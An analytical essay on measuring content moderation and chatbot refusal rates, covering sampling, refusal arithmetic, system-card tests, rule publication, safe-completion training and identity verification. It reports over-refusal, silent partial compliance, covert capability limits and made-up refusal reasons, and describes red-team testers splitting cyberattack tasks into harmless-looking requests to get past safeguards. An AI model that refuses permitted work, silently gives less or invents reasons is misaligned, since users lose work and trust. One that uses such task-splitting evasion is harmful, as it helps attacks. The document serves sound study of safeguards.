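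Reviewing 100,000 items is expensive, so companies may sample suspicious-looking items more heavily and give each one less weight when estimating the total. This makes the estimate more precise if the classifier is good at spotting harmful items. If it isn't, much of the harm will be among the items that look safe. Each of those carries a large weight, so finding one more or one fewer harmful item among them can shift the estimate considerably.

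Research samples also leave out relevant posts. Shaveet and colleagues note that even studies of pictures and videos about eating disorders often begin with a hashtag search, which misses posts without any text.

Large social platforms have published sample-based estimates of violating content for years. Facebook counts views instead of posts, so a violating post that a million people see raises the estimate more than one nobody sees. Its first figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10 to 0.11 per cent of views. YouTube put its similar measure, the violative view rate, at 0.16 to 0.18 per cent for the last quarter of 2020. The two figures aren't comparable, because Facebook's covers one kind of violation and YouTube's covers nearly all of them.

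These measures are much better evidence about safety than the number of posts removed. But each company's rules and reviewers determine what counts as a violation, so coded language that reviewers don't recognize will look harmless. Counting views also gives little weight to small closed communities, where coded language may be most common. For some rare types of violation, including those involving suicide and self-harm, Facebook has at times published only an upper limit because its samples contained too few violations for an estimate.

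AI companies have no established equivalent. The closest early attempt was Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few people. Claude describes the remaining groups, and analysts read these descriptions instead of the conversations. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right topic.

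Clio starts without a fixed list of harms, so it can find things that no classifier was built to detect. It revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also found harmful content that Anthropic's classifiers had missed in translation requests. Anthropic has since used Clio mainly to study how people use Claude, including for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work that began in 2025.

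Clio can show where a classifier may be failing, but it is a weaker check on coded language than human review of a random sample. If Claude takes a code word literally when summarizing a conversation, the summary will be wrong and Clio will group the conversation with harmless ones. Clio also discards small groups to protect privacy, so it may miss a new code that only a few people use.

Human review intrudes on privacy far more for chatbots than for social media, where most posts in a sample are already public. To find 100 violations at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 99,900 private conversations that broke no rule, some about illnesses, marriages or children. Egal and Taskin note that inspecting what children tell chatbots also conflicts with privacy laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates.

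Asking users for permission would solve the legal problem more easily than the statistical one, because people who disguise what they write are probably among the least likely to agree. A sample of volunteers would therefore leave out many of the messages the company most needs to understand.

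## Why a refusal rate can mislead

A falling refusal rate may mean that the service is wrongly refusing fewer requests, that more harm is getting through, or both. The rate is still a tempting substitute for reviewing a random sample, because a program can count refusals without anyone reading a private conversation.

### Three unknowns in one number

A service refuses the harmful requests that its filter catches, and also some harmless requests by mistake. So

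refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is the prevalence of harmful requests, *c* is the share of them that the filter catches, and *f* is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the service refuses.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 1 per cent of them are harmful. It refuses 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. That makes 8,000 + 9,900 = 17,900 refusals, or 1.79 per cent. Users then learn to disguise half of the harmful requests, and the filter catches only 20 per cent of the disguised ones. Honest users also learn wording that avoids false refusals, which halves their number. The refusal rate falls to 0.995 per cent, but the service now answers 5,000 harmful requests instead of 2,000.

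The overall refusal rate would have fallen just as far if no users had disguised their requests and the company had made a real improvement by cutting its false refusal rate to about 0.2 per cent.

| | At first | After users adapt | After the company reduces mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 8,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,900 | 4,950 | 1,950 |
| Refusal rate | 1.79% | 0.995% | 0.995% |
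| Harmful requests answered | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Even if the share of harmful requests is known, the refusal rate is not enough to judge a filter's accuracy. Suppose exactly 1 per cent of requests are harmful. A filter that catches 99.5 per cent of them and refuses no harmless requests has a refusal rate of 0.995 per cent, but so can a filter that catches no harmful requests and refuses about 1 per cent of harmless ones.

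When harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate depends mainly on how often the filter refuses harmless ones. In the first column, more than half of the refusals are mistakes. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the false refusal rate changes the overall refusal rate about as much as a 10-point change in the share of harmful requests caught. A small drop in false refusals can therefore hide a serious loss of detection.

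### Other reasons for a rise or fall

If the number of harmful requests in the example doubled and the filter stayed the same, the refusal rate would rise to 2.58 per cent. The company could truthfully announce that it was stopping twice as many harmful requests, although it would also be answering twice as many.

The refusal rate can fall because users give up. Suppose the users who receive half of the mistaken refusals stop asking those questions, like the DALL-E user who dropped ideas for fear of another warning. The refusal rate falls to 1.3 per cent. Even the false refusal rate halves, because users no longer send the harmless requests most likely to trigger the filter. A company that measured both rates would see an improvement, although its filter had not changed and some customers had lost a use for the product.

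Growth elsewhere in the business has a similar effect. If the company launches a coding tool that brings in another million harmless requests, none of which trigger the filter, the overall refusal rate halves to about 0.9 per cent, even though nobody's chances of being refused have changed.

The company may also have relaxed the filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model while still refining the classifier. It later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks in its tests by 85 per cent. But someone who had only a chart of fallbacks in live use, and had missed the announcement, could not have ruled out that biologists had learned to reword their questions or had gone elsewhere.

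### Messages, tasks and people

If a chatbot refuses a person's first three attempts at a task and answers the fourth, the refusal rate is 75 per cent by message. The rate by task is 0 per cent if a task counts as refused only when the person never gets an answer, and 100 per cent if it counts as refused whenever it includes a refusal.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Suppose a filter refuses a certain permitted request half the time, at random, and 1,000 people make that request. If they all resend it until they get an answer, they will send about 2,000 messages and get about 1,000 refusals. If they all give up after one refusal, they will send 1,000 messages and get about 500 refusals. The refusal rate per message is 50 per cent in both cases, even though everyone gets an answer in the first case and only about half do in the second.

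Counting by message also gives great weight to persistent people. If 100 attackers each sent 200 variations of a prompt to the service in the first example, and it refused them all, they would add 20,000 refusals, more than doubling the total. A chart of refusals would show this as a surge in misuse, even though it came from only 100 people.

Some harm is visible only when the requests that make up a task are judged together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get help with cyberattacks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. In ten sessions, the testers split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, a kind Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions led to a working attack after the testers brought in a second, less capable model. These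 four sessions would add nothing to a count of missed harm by message, but might add four cases to a count by task.

The share of messages affected can also hide how much a filter affects a few customers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's originally hidden limits on help with building rival AI systems would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30 per cent of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, so the true share would probably be lower, but it could still be large enough to disrupt their work.

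### A quarter of a million refused pictures

Some companies publish a count of refusals without a rate. OpenAI (2024) estimated that, in the month before that year's US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates. Readers could take this number as a measure of how much election fakery the company prevented, and Gao and colleagues cite it as an example of moderation against possible misinformation.

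At the time, ChatGPT's rules barred it from making pictures of any real person, whatever the purpose. It would have refused both someone who wanted a cartoon of Donald Trump for a birthday card and someone who planned to deceive voters. Both refusals were correct under OpenAI's policy, so even a perfect count of correct refusals would not measure how many people meant harm.

Retries make the number even harder to interpret. The 250,000 refusals could come from 250,000 people who each asked once or 50,000 who each asked five times. The number also leaves out reworded requests that produced a picture. Without the total number of requests for pictures of the candidates, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT refused nearly all of them or only the most obvious ones.

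The count does show that ChatGPT enforced the rule on many requests. To estimate how much deception this prevented, OpenAI would have needed to know what people planned to do with the pictures and whether they made them with another tool instead.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal rate also depends on which replies count as refusals. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about subjects such as religion, policing and abortion. They ran the test roughly every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time on average and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese.

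The researchers took the drop in refusal rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to confirm OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in about 70 per cent of its refusals, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. Without the refusals that mention length, both models' rates are between 1.1 and 1.2 per cent. Most of the drop may therefore have occurred because GPT-5 copies out long texts more readily, and may have little to do with sensitive subjects.

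Length may not always have been the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, with the explanation that it was too long, but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Models can also cite a safety rule that had nothing to do with the failure, so the stated reason is a poor guide to whether a refusal belongs in a safety statistic.

GPT-5's rate also leaves out soft refusals, in which a model offers a summary instead of the text, removes passages, or agrees to repeat the whole page and then stops partway. Removing passages was most common with GPT-5. Dai and colleagues studied such replies separately but did not count them, because finding them meant checking hundreds of candidates by hand. The share of requests that GPT-5 failed to fulfil was therefore higher than 1.2 per cent. A company that trains its model to redirect people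 instead of declining will report fewer refusals even if users get no more of what they asked for.

To find open refusals, the researchers searched for a list of set phrases such as "I can't repeat". They had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. If a company upgrades its model but keeps its old list, its measured refusal rate can fall because the new model words its refusals differently.

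A refusal rate is likely to mislead if it is measured by counting apologies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models from different years. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4 per cent. A program that searched for "I'm sorry" would report that refusals had nearly disappeared.

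Their study counts refusals more carefully. It first classifies each reply by whether it did all, part or none of what the user requested. For replies that did none of it, the study also records the reason, such as company policy or the ethics of the request, and whether the model declined openly or left the user to infer it. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another AI model sort the 3,200 replies. The refusal rate in their data depends on which replies one counts as refusals.

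| Replies that count as refusals | Share of all replies |
|---|---|
| The model openly declines | About 69% |
| As above, or the user has to infer that it has declined | 77% |
| As above, or a separate filter blocks the request | About 79% |
| As above, or the model does only part of the task | About 83% |

The AI model that sorted the replies agreed with human judges about the basic outcome in 95 of 100 test cases, so differences of a few points could partly be sorting errors. Still, two analysts could honestly report refusal rates of 69 and 83 per cent from the same replies. A third might count some refusals as answers, because 39 per cent of them also included safer information or content that the responding model chose itself.

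An older experiment on GPT-3.5 showed that the choice of counting method can even create an apparent difference in refusal rates between groups of users. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. Without an introduction, the model used more stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it did not refuse more often overall. With one, it tended to change the subject more gently. A search for stock phrases would therefore have wrongly suggested that introducing yourself reduces refusals.

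The invented users' politics also affected how often GPT-3.5 refused. When asked to argue for conservative positions, it refused conservative users 44 per cent of the time and liberal users 76 per cent. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68 per cent of the time and liberals 40 per cent. If each group asked for equal numbers of both, the average refusal rates would be 56 per cent for conservatives and 58 per cent for liberals, and the model would look even-handed.

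GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and the study selected requests that it refused only some of the time, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen. But the same arithmetic applies to any model, so a steady overall refusal rate can hide large differences in who gets refused and for what.

A reply can contain a refusal and still be harmful. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the model declined to give the dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict and marked many such replies as failures, even when the model discouraged drug use. A search for refusal words would have counted them as successful refusals.

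Testing firms also differ in how they score questions that are redirected to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, Artificial Analysis included the substitute model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every redirected question as a failure. In a test called Agents' Last Exam, the switch happened mid-task and appeared in a separate log entry, so anyone who read only the replies would have missed it.

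The same article shows how much a rate depends on the questions. In a single month, Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 9 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity.

### Fixed prompts and live requests

Companies report safety test results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. These tests avoid the problem of three unknowns because the company chooses the prompts. If every prompt is harmful, *p* is 1 and the refusal rate equals the share of harm caught, while if every prompt is harmless, *p* is 0 and it equals the false refusal rate.

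A high refusal rate is good in the first kind of test and bad in the second. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI rightly presents this as progress.

Anthropic tests harmful and harmless prompts separately. For harmful prompts, its main measure is the share of replies that do not help with the harm, whether or not the model refuses. The prompts for Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave a harmless reply 94.67 per cent of the time with no instructions from Anthropic, and 99.53 per cent of the time with the instructions used in Anthropic's own app. It failed about eleven times as often without the instructions. Neither test included the classifiers that run beside the model in live use, so neither figure is an estimate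 of how often real users get harmful help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI built its main tests from difficult real conversations, including cases that its existing models handled badly. Some other prompts came from AI models trained to trick earlier versions of GPT, so those versions were bound to do poorly on them. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores from different system cards, because it changes the prompts, policies and grading between them.

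One advantage of fixed prompts over live requests is that their wording stays the same, so a change in the refusal rate must come from the model, the filter or chance. Dai and colleagues used this to detect changes that OpenAI had not announced. For example, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent in two weeks. That topic had at most ten pages, so a handful of them could have caused the whole increase.

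GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion also rose, from none to 20 per cent, which was just two pages. GPT-4.1's rose to 30 per cent soon afterwards. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused the general page on abortion 88 times and gave soft refusals the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular tests. A single result for a borderline page is therefore weak evidence, but the repeated tests make a real increase likely.

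The fixed wording is also the main weakness of these tests. In the worked example, a set of test prompts written before users adapted would contain no disguised requests. The filter would still catch 80 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test, but only 50 per cent in live use. The company's reports would describe the test results accurately but overstate how well the filter works in the live service.

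Tests in which the attacker adapts are closer to real conditions. OpenAI let automated attackers read Astra's replies and change their approach, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is much stricter than an average, because a model that resists 99 per cent of attempts has only a 37 per cent chance of resisting 100 in a row, if the attempts are independent. But automated attackers may not write like real users, and these tests don't measure what happens to honest people who change their wording.

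Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on real requests. An AI model selected purely defensive sessions from a mixture of cybersecurity sessions with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. These requests are better evidence about honest users than invented prompts would be. However, people wrote them for older models with different filters, and some will word their requests differently after encountering Fable's filters.

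For another test, Anthropic used requests that its existing monitors had flagged as attempts to find software vulnerabilities. If the monitors miss disguised requests, those requests will also be missing from the test.

### Better ways to count

To separate retries from new requests, a company could group messages from the same account with the same aim into one task, for instance if they were sent within a day. It could then report how many tasks began with a refusal and how many never received an answer. For permitted tasks, these figures measure inconvenience and lost use, respectively. For forbidden tasks, the company could report how many attempts people needed to get an answer. An AI model or a reviewer would have to judge whether two messages have the same aim, and the grouping would miss retries on another account or service.

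Companies should also report missed harm and false refusals side by side. OpenAI does this for test prompts in a chart that plots Astra's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, so a model can't appear to improve just by refusing more. For live requests, a company can start by having people review a random sample of refusals. If *R* is the refusal rate and *q* is the share of refusals that are correct, then

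*c* = *qR* / *p* and *f* = (1 − *q*)*R* / (1 − *p*).

In the worked example, about 50 per cent of refusals are correct after users adapt, and about 80 per cent are correct if the company reduces its mistakes instead. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but reviewers could distinguish them by reading 200 refusals. To work out *c* and *f*, the company would still need to estimate prevalence from a random sample of all requests. The sample of refusals should include soft ones, or the estimated false refusal rate will be too low.

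Test prompts need regular updates from live wording, but replacing them all at once can make a better filter look worse. Suppose that after users adapt, the company trains a new filter that catches 50 per cent of disguised requests instead of 20, and still catches 80 per cent of plain ones. It would score 65 per cent on new prompts, half of them disguised, while the old filter scored 80 per cent on the old, plain prompts. The company can avoid this problem by running both filters on both sets. The old filter would score only 50 per cent on the new prompts, which would show that the new filter is better and that users' wording has become harder to recognise.

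New prompts should come from a random sample of requests as well as from flagged ones, so the test can include requests the filter missed. Reviewers could rewrite them to remove personal details while keeping the style. Outside researchers can repeat tests on fixed prompts but can't access live requests unless a company shares them. They also pay for every test. Dai and colleagues estimated that running their test weekly would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year in fees, and repeating each prompt enough times to measure how much responses vary by chance could multiply that by a hundred.

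Finally, companies should publish the number of requests, tasks and accounts behind a refusal rate, the products it covers, and how they define a refusal. For the election pictures, OpenAI could have reported how many accounts made the 250,000 requests, how many requests for pictures of the candidates ChatGPT received in total, and how many such pictures reviewers found in a random sample of its output.

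## Whether to publish the rules, explain refusals, or change what is refused

Better counting can show a company how much trouble its filter causes, but it doesn't reduce that trouble. To do that, the company could publish more of its rules, explain each refusal, give limited answers instead of refusing, or check who is asking. A good choice would give honest users less reason to disguise their requests, without helping evaders much or making the records harder to interpret.

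### Publishing the rules

Social media companies say they keep their criteria secret because spammers and scammers would exploit them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejects this argument. Security engineers want a system that works even when attackers understand it, and they consider "security through obscurity" futile. EFF compares creators to employees whose boss docks their pay for breaking rules he won't disclose. Some TikTok creators keep shared documents listing hundreds of words they suspect trigger the filter.

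The engineers' principle works well for encryption because the only secret is the key, which is easy to replace. A filter that judges language has no key, so if a company published its classifier, an attacker could test any number of wordings on a private copy and send only the one that passed. Email providers don't publish the details of their spam filters, and tax authorities seldom reveal exactly what triggers an audit, although EFF also says that content moderation is the only major field where people accept the excuse "if I told you how it worked, it would stop working".

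EFF is right that a filter is weak if it fails once people learn a list of words, because users of a popular service will work out much of the list anyway. Ghalme and colleagues showed that secrecy can also increase a filter's mistakes if the company has already tightened the rule because it expects users to game it.

A company can publish what it forbids without publishing how its software detects violations. Publishing the policy helps honest users most, because attackers usually already know that their requests are forbidden. Detection details are more useful to attackers.

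In its August 2026 post about Fable 5, Anthropic described what the biology classifier should block but not how it scores a request. The post lists uses that should now work, such as interpreting lab results, and subjects that still fall back to a weaker model, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also explains that the classifier has a safety margin, within which it blocks requests that are very likely harmless. A virologist who reads this can stop rewording and use another model. Outsiders who study fallbacks learn that a block on virology is deliberate. An attacker learns little beyond what a few test questions would have revealed.

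Publishing a policy does not help if the filter does not match it. The man whose surgery photographs Facebook removed knew the rules allowed them but stopped posting them anyway.

### Europe's duty to give reasons

The DSA requires platforms to describe their moderation rules and tools, including automated tools, in their terms of service. When a platform removes or demotes a post, it must also tell the author what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used software to decide, and how to contest the decision. The explanation must be specific enough for the author to contest the decision, but the platform doesn't have to reveal its classifier or the score that triggered the decision. The law partly addresses the platforms' argument for secrecy by exempting deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so spammers have no right to an explanation.

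A creator who learns that TikTok removed a video under its harassment rule can appeal instead of guessing which word caused the removal. Explanations can also prevent false theories, but platforms do not always give them. Danny Mekić, for example, learned why X had restricted his account only after he sued.

Nobody appears to have measured whether these reasons lead Europeans to use coded language less often. The most relevant evidence is the study of Facebook comments, in which people who learned that Facebook had removed a comment became less likely to post similar ones. They may have behaved better, or they may have learned to word such comments differently, which a classifier that missed the new wording would register as better behaviour. Researchers can't answer the question from the public database of reasons because it leaves out the posts.

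The duty may not help chatbot users. It covers restrictions on content that people have given a service to store or publish, and a refusal doesn't clearly count as such a restriction.

### What refusals explain

Most chatbot refusals give a reason, but few cite a rule. When Li and colleagues sent harmful prompts to 16 models, 70 per cent of the refusals called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, 23 per cent gave no reason, and only 6 per cent cited the company's policy. Even when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40 per cent of refusals condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. The researchers did not test how users react, but someone with an honest reason for asking learns nothing useful from being told the request is wrong.

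OpenAI's notices for blocked security questions are more informative. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows one that describes the concern as "possible cybersecurity risk" and includes a link for security professionals who want authorisation. It also advises anyone who thinks the block is a mistake to "try rephrasing your request", without indicating what to change. Some of the reworded requests in OpenAI's logs therefore come from users following the company's own advice.

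More detailed refusals would help honest chatbot users more than evaders. An evader can often find the offending part of a request by trial and error, so naming it saves them little work. But it could let an honest user correct a misunderstanding instead of giving up. Testing is slower on social media, so a detailed reason saves evaders much more time there.

Any explanation of a refusal also has to be true. Chatbots sometimes give made-up reasons, so the notice should be based on the category the classifier recorded, as Anthropic's messages to programmers are.

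### How people react to different refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a refusal changes how people feel about it. The researchers wrote neutral questions that are harmless or harmful depending on the asker's motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn into insults. The researchers kept 45 questions whose motives were clear to at least five of six human judges, and used 20 of them in the experiment. The questions covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

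Each of 480 participants in the United States used four chatbots and saw two questions for each, one with a good motive and one with a bad one. This produced 3,840 judgements. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

| Style | Content of the reply |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
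| Partial compliance | Gives vague or general information without mentioning that anything is missing |
| Full compliance | Answers the question completely |

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, including how helpful and how frustrating it was. Their assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. They liked full answers best, partial compliance second, and direct refusals least. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Explained refusals did slightly better than redirection, especially on transparency.

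In one comparison, people with a bad motive reacted more negatively to a refusal than people with a good motive did. A company therefore can't assume that an angry response means the refusal was a mistake.

The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what the participant expected. But participants judged this match themselves just after reading the reply, and anyone who liked a reply would probably also say it met their expectations.

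The experiment provides little evidence about rewording, because participants judged prepared replies and could not try again. They also had no real need for the information, so they lost nothing by getting a vague answer. Someone actually compiling a joke book might have pressed for more or gone elsewhere. The researchers also could not check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles.

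Partial compliance is also a doubtful model for honest design. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance", which makes it a soft refusal by definition. People may have preferred it partly because they didn't notice that anything was missing. Of the five styles, redirection is the closest to an open version of the same reply, and participants liked it less. The nine AI models tested seldom used partial compliance, and reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it lowest. If developers trained models to match users' preferences, silent omissions could become much more common.

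In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send their own prompt to two AI models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Each comparison involved a single prompt. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies, and it agreed with his own labels 88 per cent of the time.

| Kind of reply | How often users preferred it | How often they preferred it to an ordinary answer |
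|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

A refusal looks especially bad beside a full answer, so these figures probably overstate how much people mind a refusal on its own. But the comparison between the two kinds of refusal suggests that people mind a judgement about their request more than an admission that the model can't do something.

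Users preferred the ethical refusal 11 per cent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged their prompt, and 7 per cent of the time when it had not. Seventy per cent of the prompts that received an ethical refusal were unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of those refusals may have been false, but 70 per cent is not a false refusal rate, because the tool doesn't cover everything that a developer's policy forbids.

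Users preferred ethical refusals 9 percentage points more often when the refusals were one standard deviation longer. Pasch suggests that people appreciate reasons and alternatives. However, the same increase in length went with a rise of about 8 points across all replies, so users may simply like longer replies. The data also don't cover what users did after voting, so they don't show whether a longer explanation leads people to accept a refusal or to reword the request.

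### Judging the answer instead of the question

Instead of only explaining refusals, a company can change what the model is trying to prevent. OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse, which made wording very important. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a substance used in fireworks, o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the other, which was only a little blunter.

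OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, focuses on whether the answer is safe. A model first writes example replies with the company's policy as a reference. Each reply is a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives. OpenAI then trains the new model on these examples without including the policy text.

In the next stage, the model practises on prompts and receives a reward for each reply. The reward is

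*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing the task or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows.

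OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime, which used to forbid answering what looked like requests for instructions. The new version forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide.

Giving a general answer instead of refusing should reduce the reward for rewording. In the earlier threshold example, an answer was worth two units of effort, so a refused user would put up to two units into disguising the request. If the plain request now gets a general answer worth 1.5 units, a disguise can gain the user at most 0.5 more. Someone who wants dangerous details gains nothing from a disguise if the model detects those details in its own answer. But an attacker can still split a task into parts that each look harmless, as the testers of Fable 5.1 did.

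Wording still matters when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, because OpenAI's policy then requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. This is sensible, but it also gives people with harmful aims a reason to hide them.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT conversations and collected four replies to each. The new training made replies safer when a request's purpose was unclear, but made little difference to safety when the purpose was clearly harmless or harmful. Among harmful requests, it did slightly worse on those about crime.

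Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old one in 30 per cent; the rest were ties.

GPT-5, which had the new training, also gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the purpose was unclear and 10 points when it was harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the safety training may not explain all of the improvement.

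The large gain in helpfulness on harmful requests comes partly from how the answers were scored. A flat refusal got the lowest of four marks by definition, and general safety advice got the next one up. The researchers did not test whether getting a general answer makes people less likely to reword a request to disguise it, so this effect remains a prediction.

The method can leave honest specialists worse off. When GPT-5 received the fireworks question that o3 had answered, it withheld the calculations and suggested asking the manufacturer. A licensed technician would have got a more useful answer from o3. If GPT-5 applies the same standard to its answers each time, rewording the question won't help the technician.

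GPT-5 at least said what it was leaving out. When a model silently gives less, the user doesn't know to look elsewhere, and a count of refusals doesn't include the omission. People who discover silent limits may also stop trusting the service. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage".

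Open limits also help outsiders interpret test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls from 93 to 56 per cent if each redirected question counts as a failure. Testers could calculate both figures because they could see which questions the safeguards had redirected. A company that uses limited answers could keep this advantage by having the model mention each omission and recording it in a separate field of the log.

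### Checking who is asking

Some professionals need details that a safe general answer leaves out. In February 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work", and it began to loosen some of them for security workers who prove their identity. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

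OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, to check that a repair has succeeded. By default, GPT-5.5 declines, but it writes the demonstration for a verified defender. It declines again if the defender wants to try the demonstration on a live system, which requires GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI has given to a smaller group with stricter checks. OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

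Anthropic reorganised its own scheme into three tiers in October 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system | Organisations | 75 |
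| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks to test power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration number and confirm security measures such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the longer reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

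People who qualify for verification have much less need to disguise their requests, because they no longer have to claim permission in a prompt. Claiming permission that way did not help the students at the cyber defence contest. However, Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work.

The main risk is that an attacker steals or misuses a verified account. That is probably why both companies require strong login protection, and why Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data for monitoring. Anthropic also forbids participants to use their access on behalf of customers without separate approval.

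Many honest people remain unverified. Anthropic's scheme excludes free accounts, and individuals can't get permission for offensive testing. A new testing firm without recognised credentials can't apply for Red Team Access until its business registration is a year old. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may also turn down applicants because of their country's legal environment, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Others may qualify but not want to hand over a passport to ask a question.

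Biologists have had to wait longer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers and offers less restricted service to selected institutions with OpenAI contracts. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, also from OpenAI, describes a tier for vetted organisations, which must supply information about themselves and their planned work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. All three routes are for institutions, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access.

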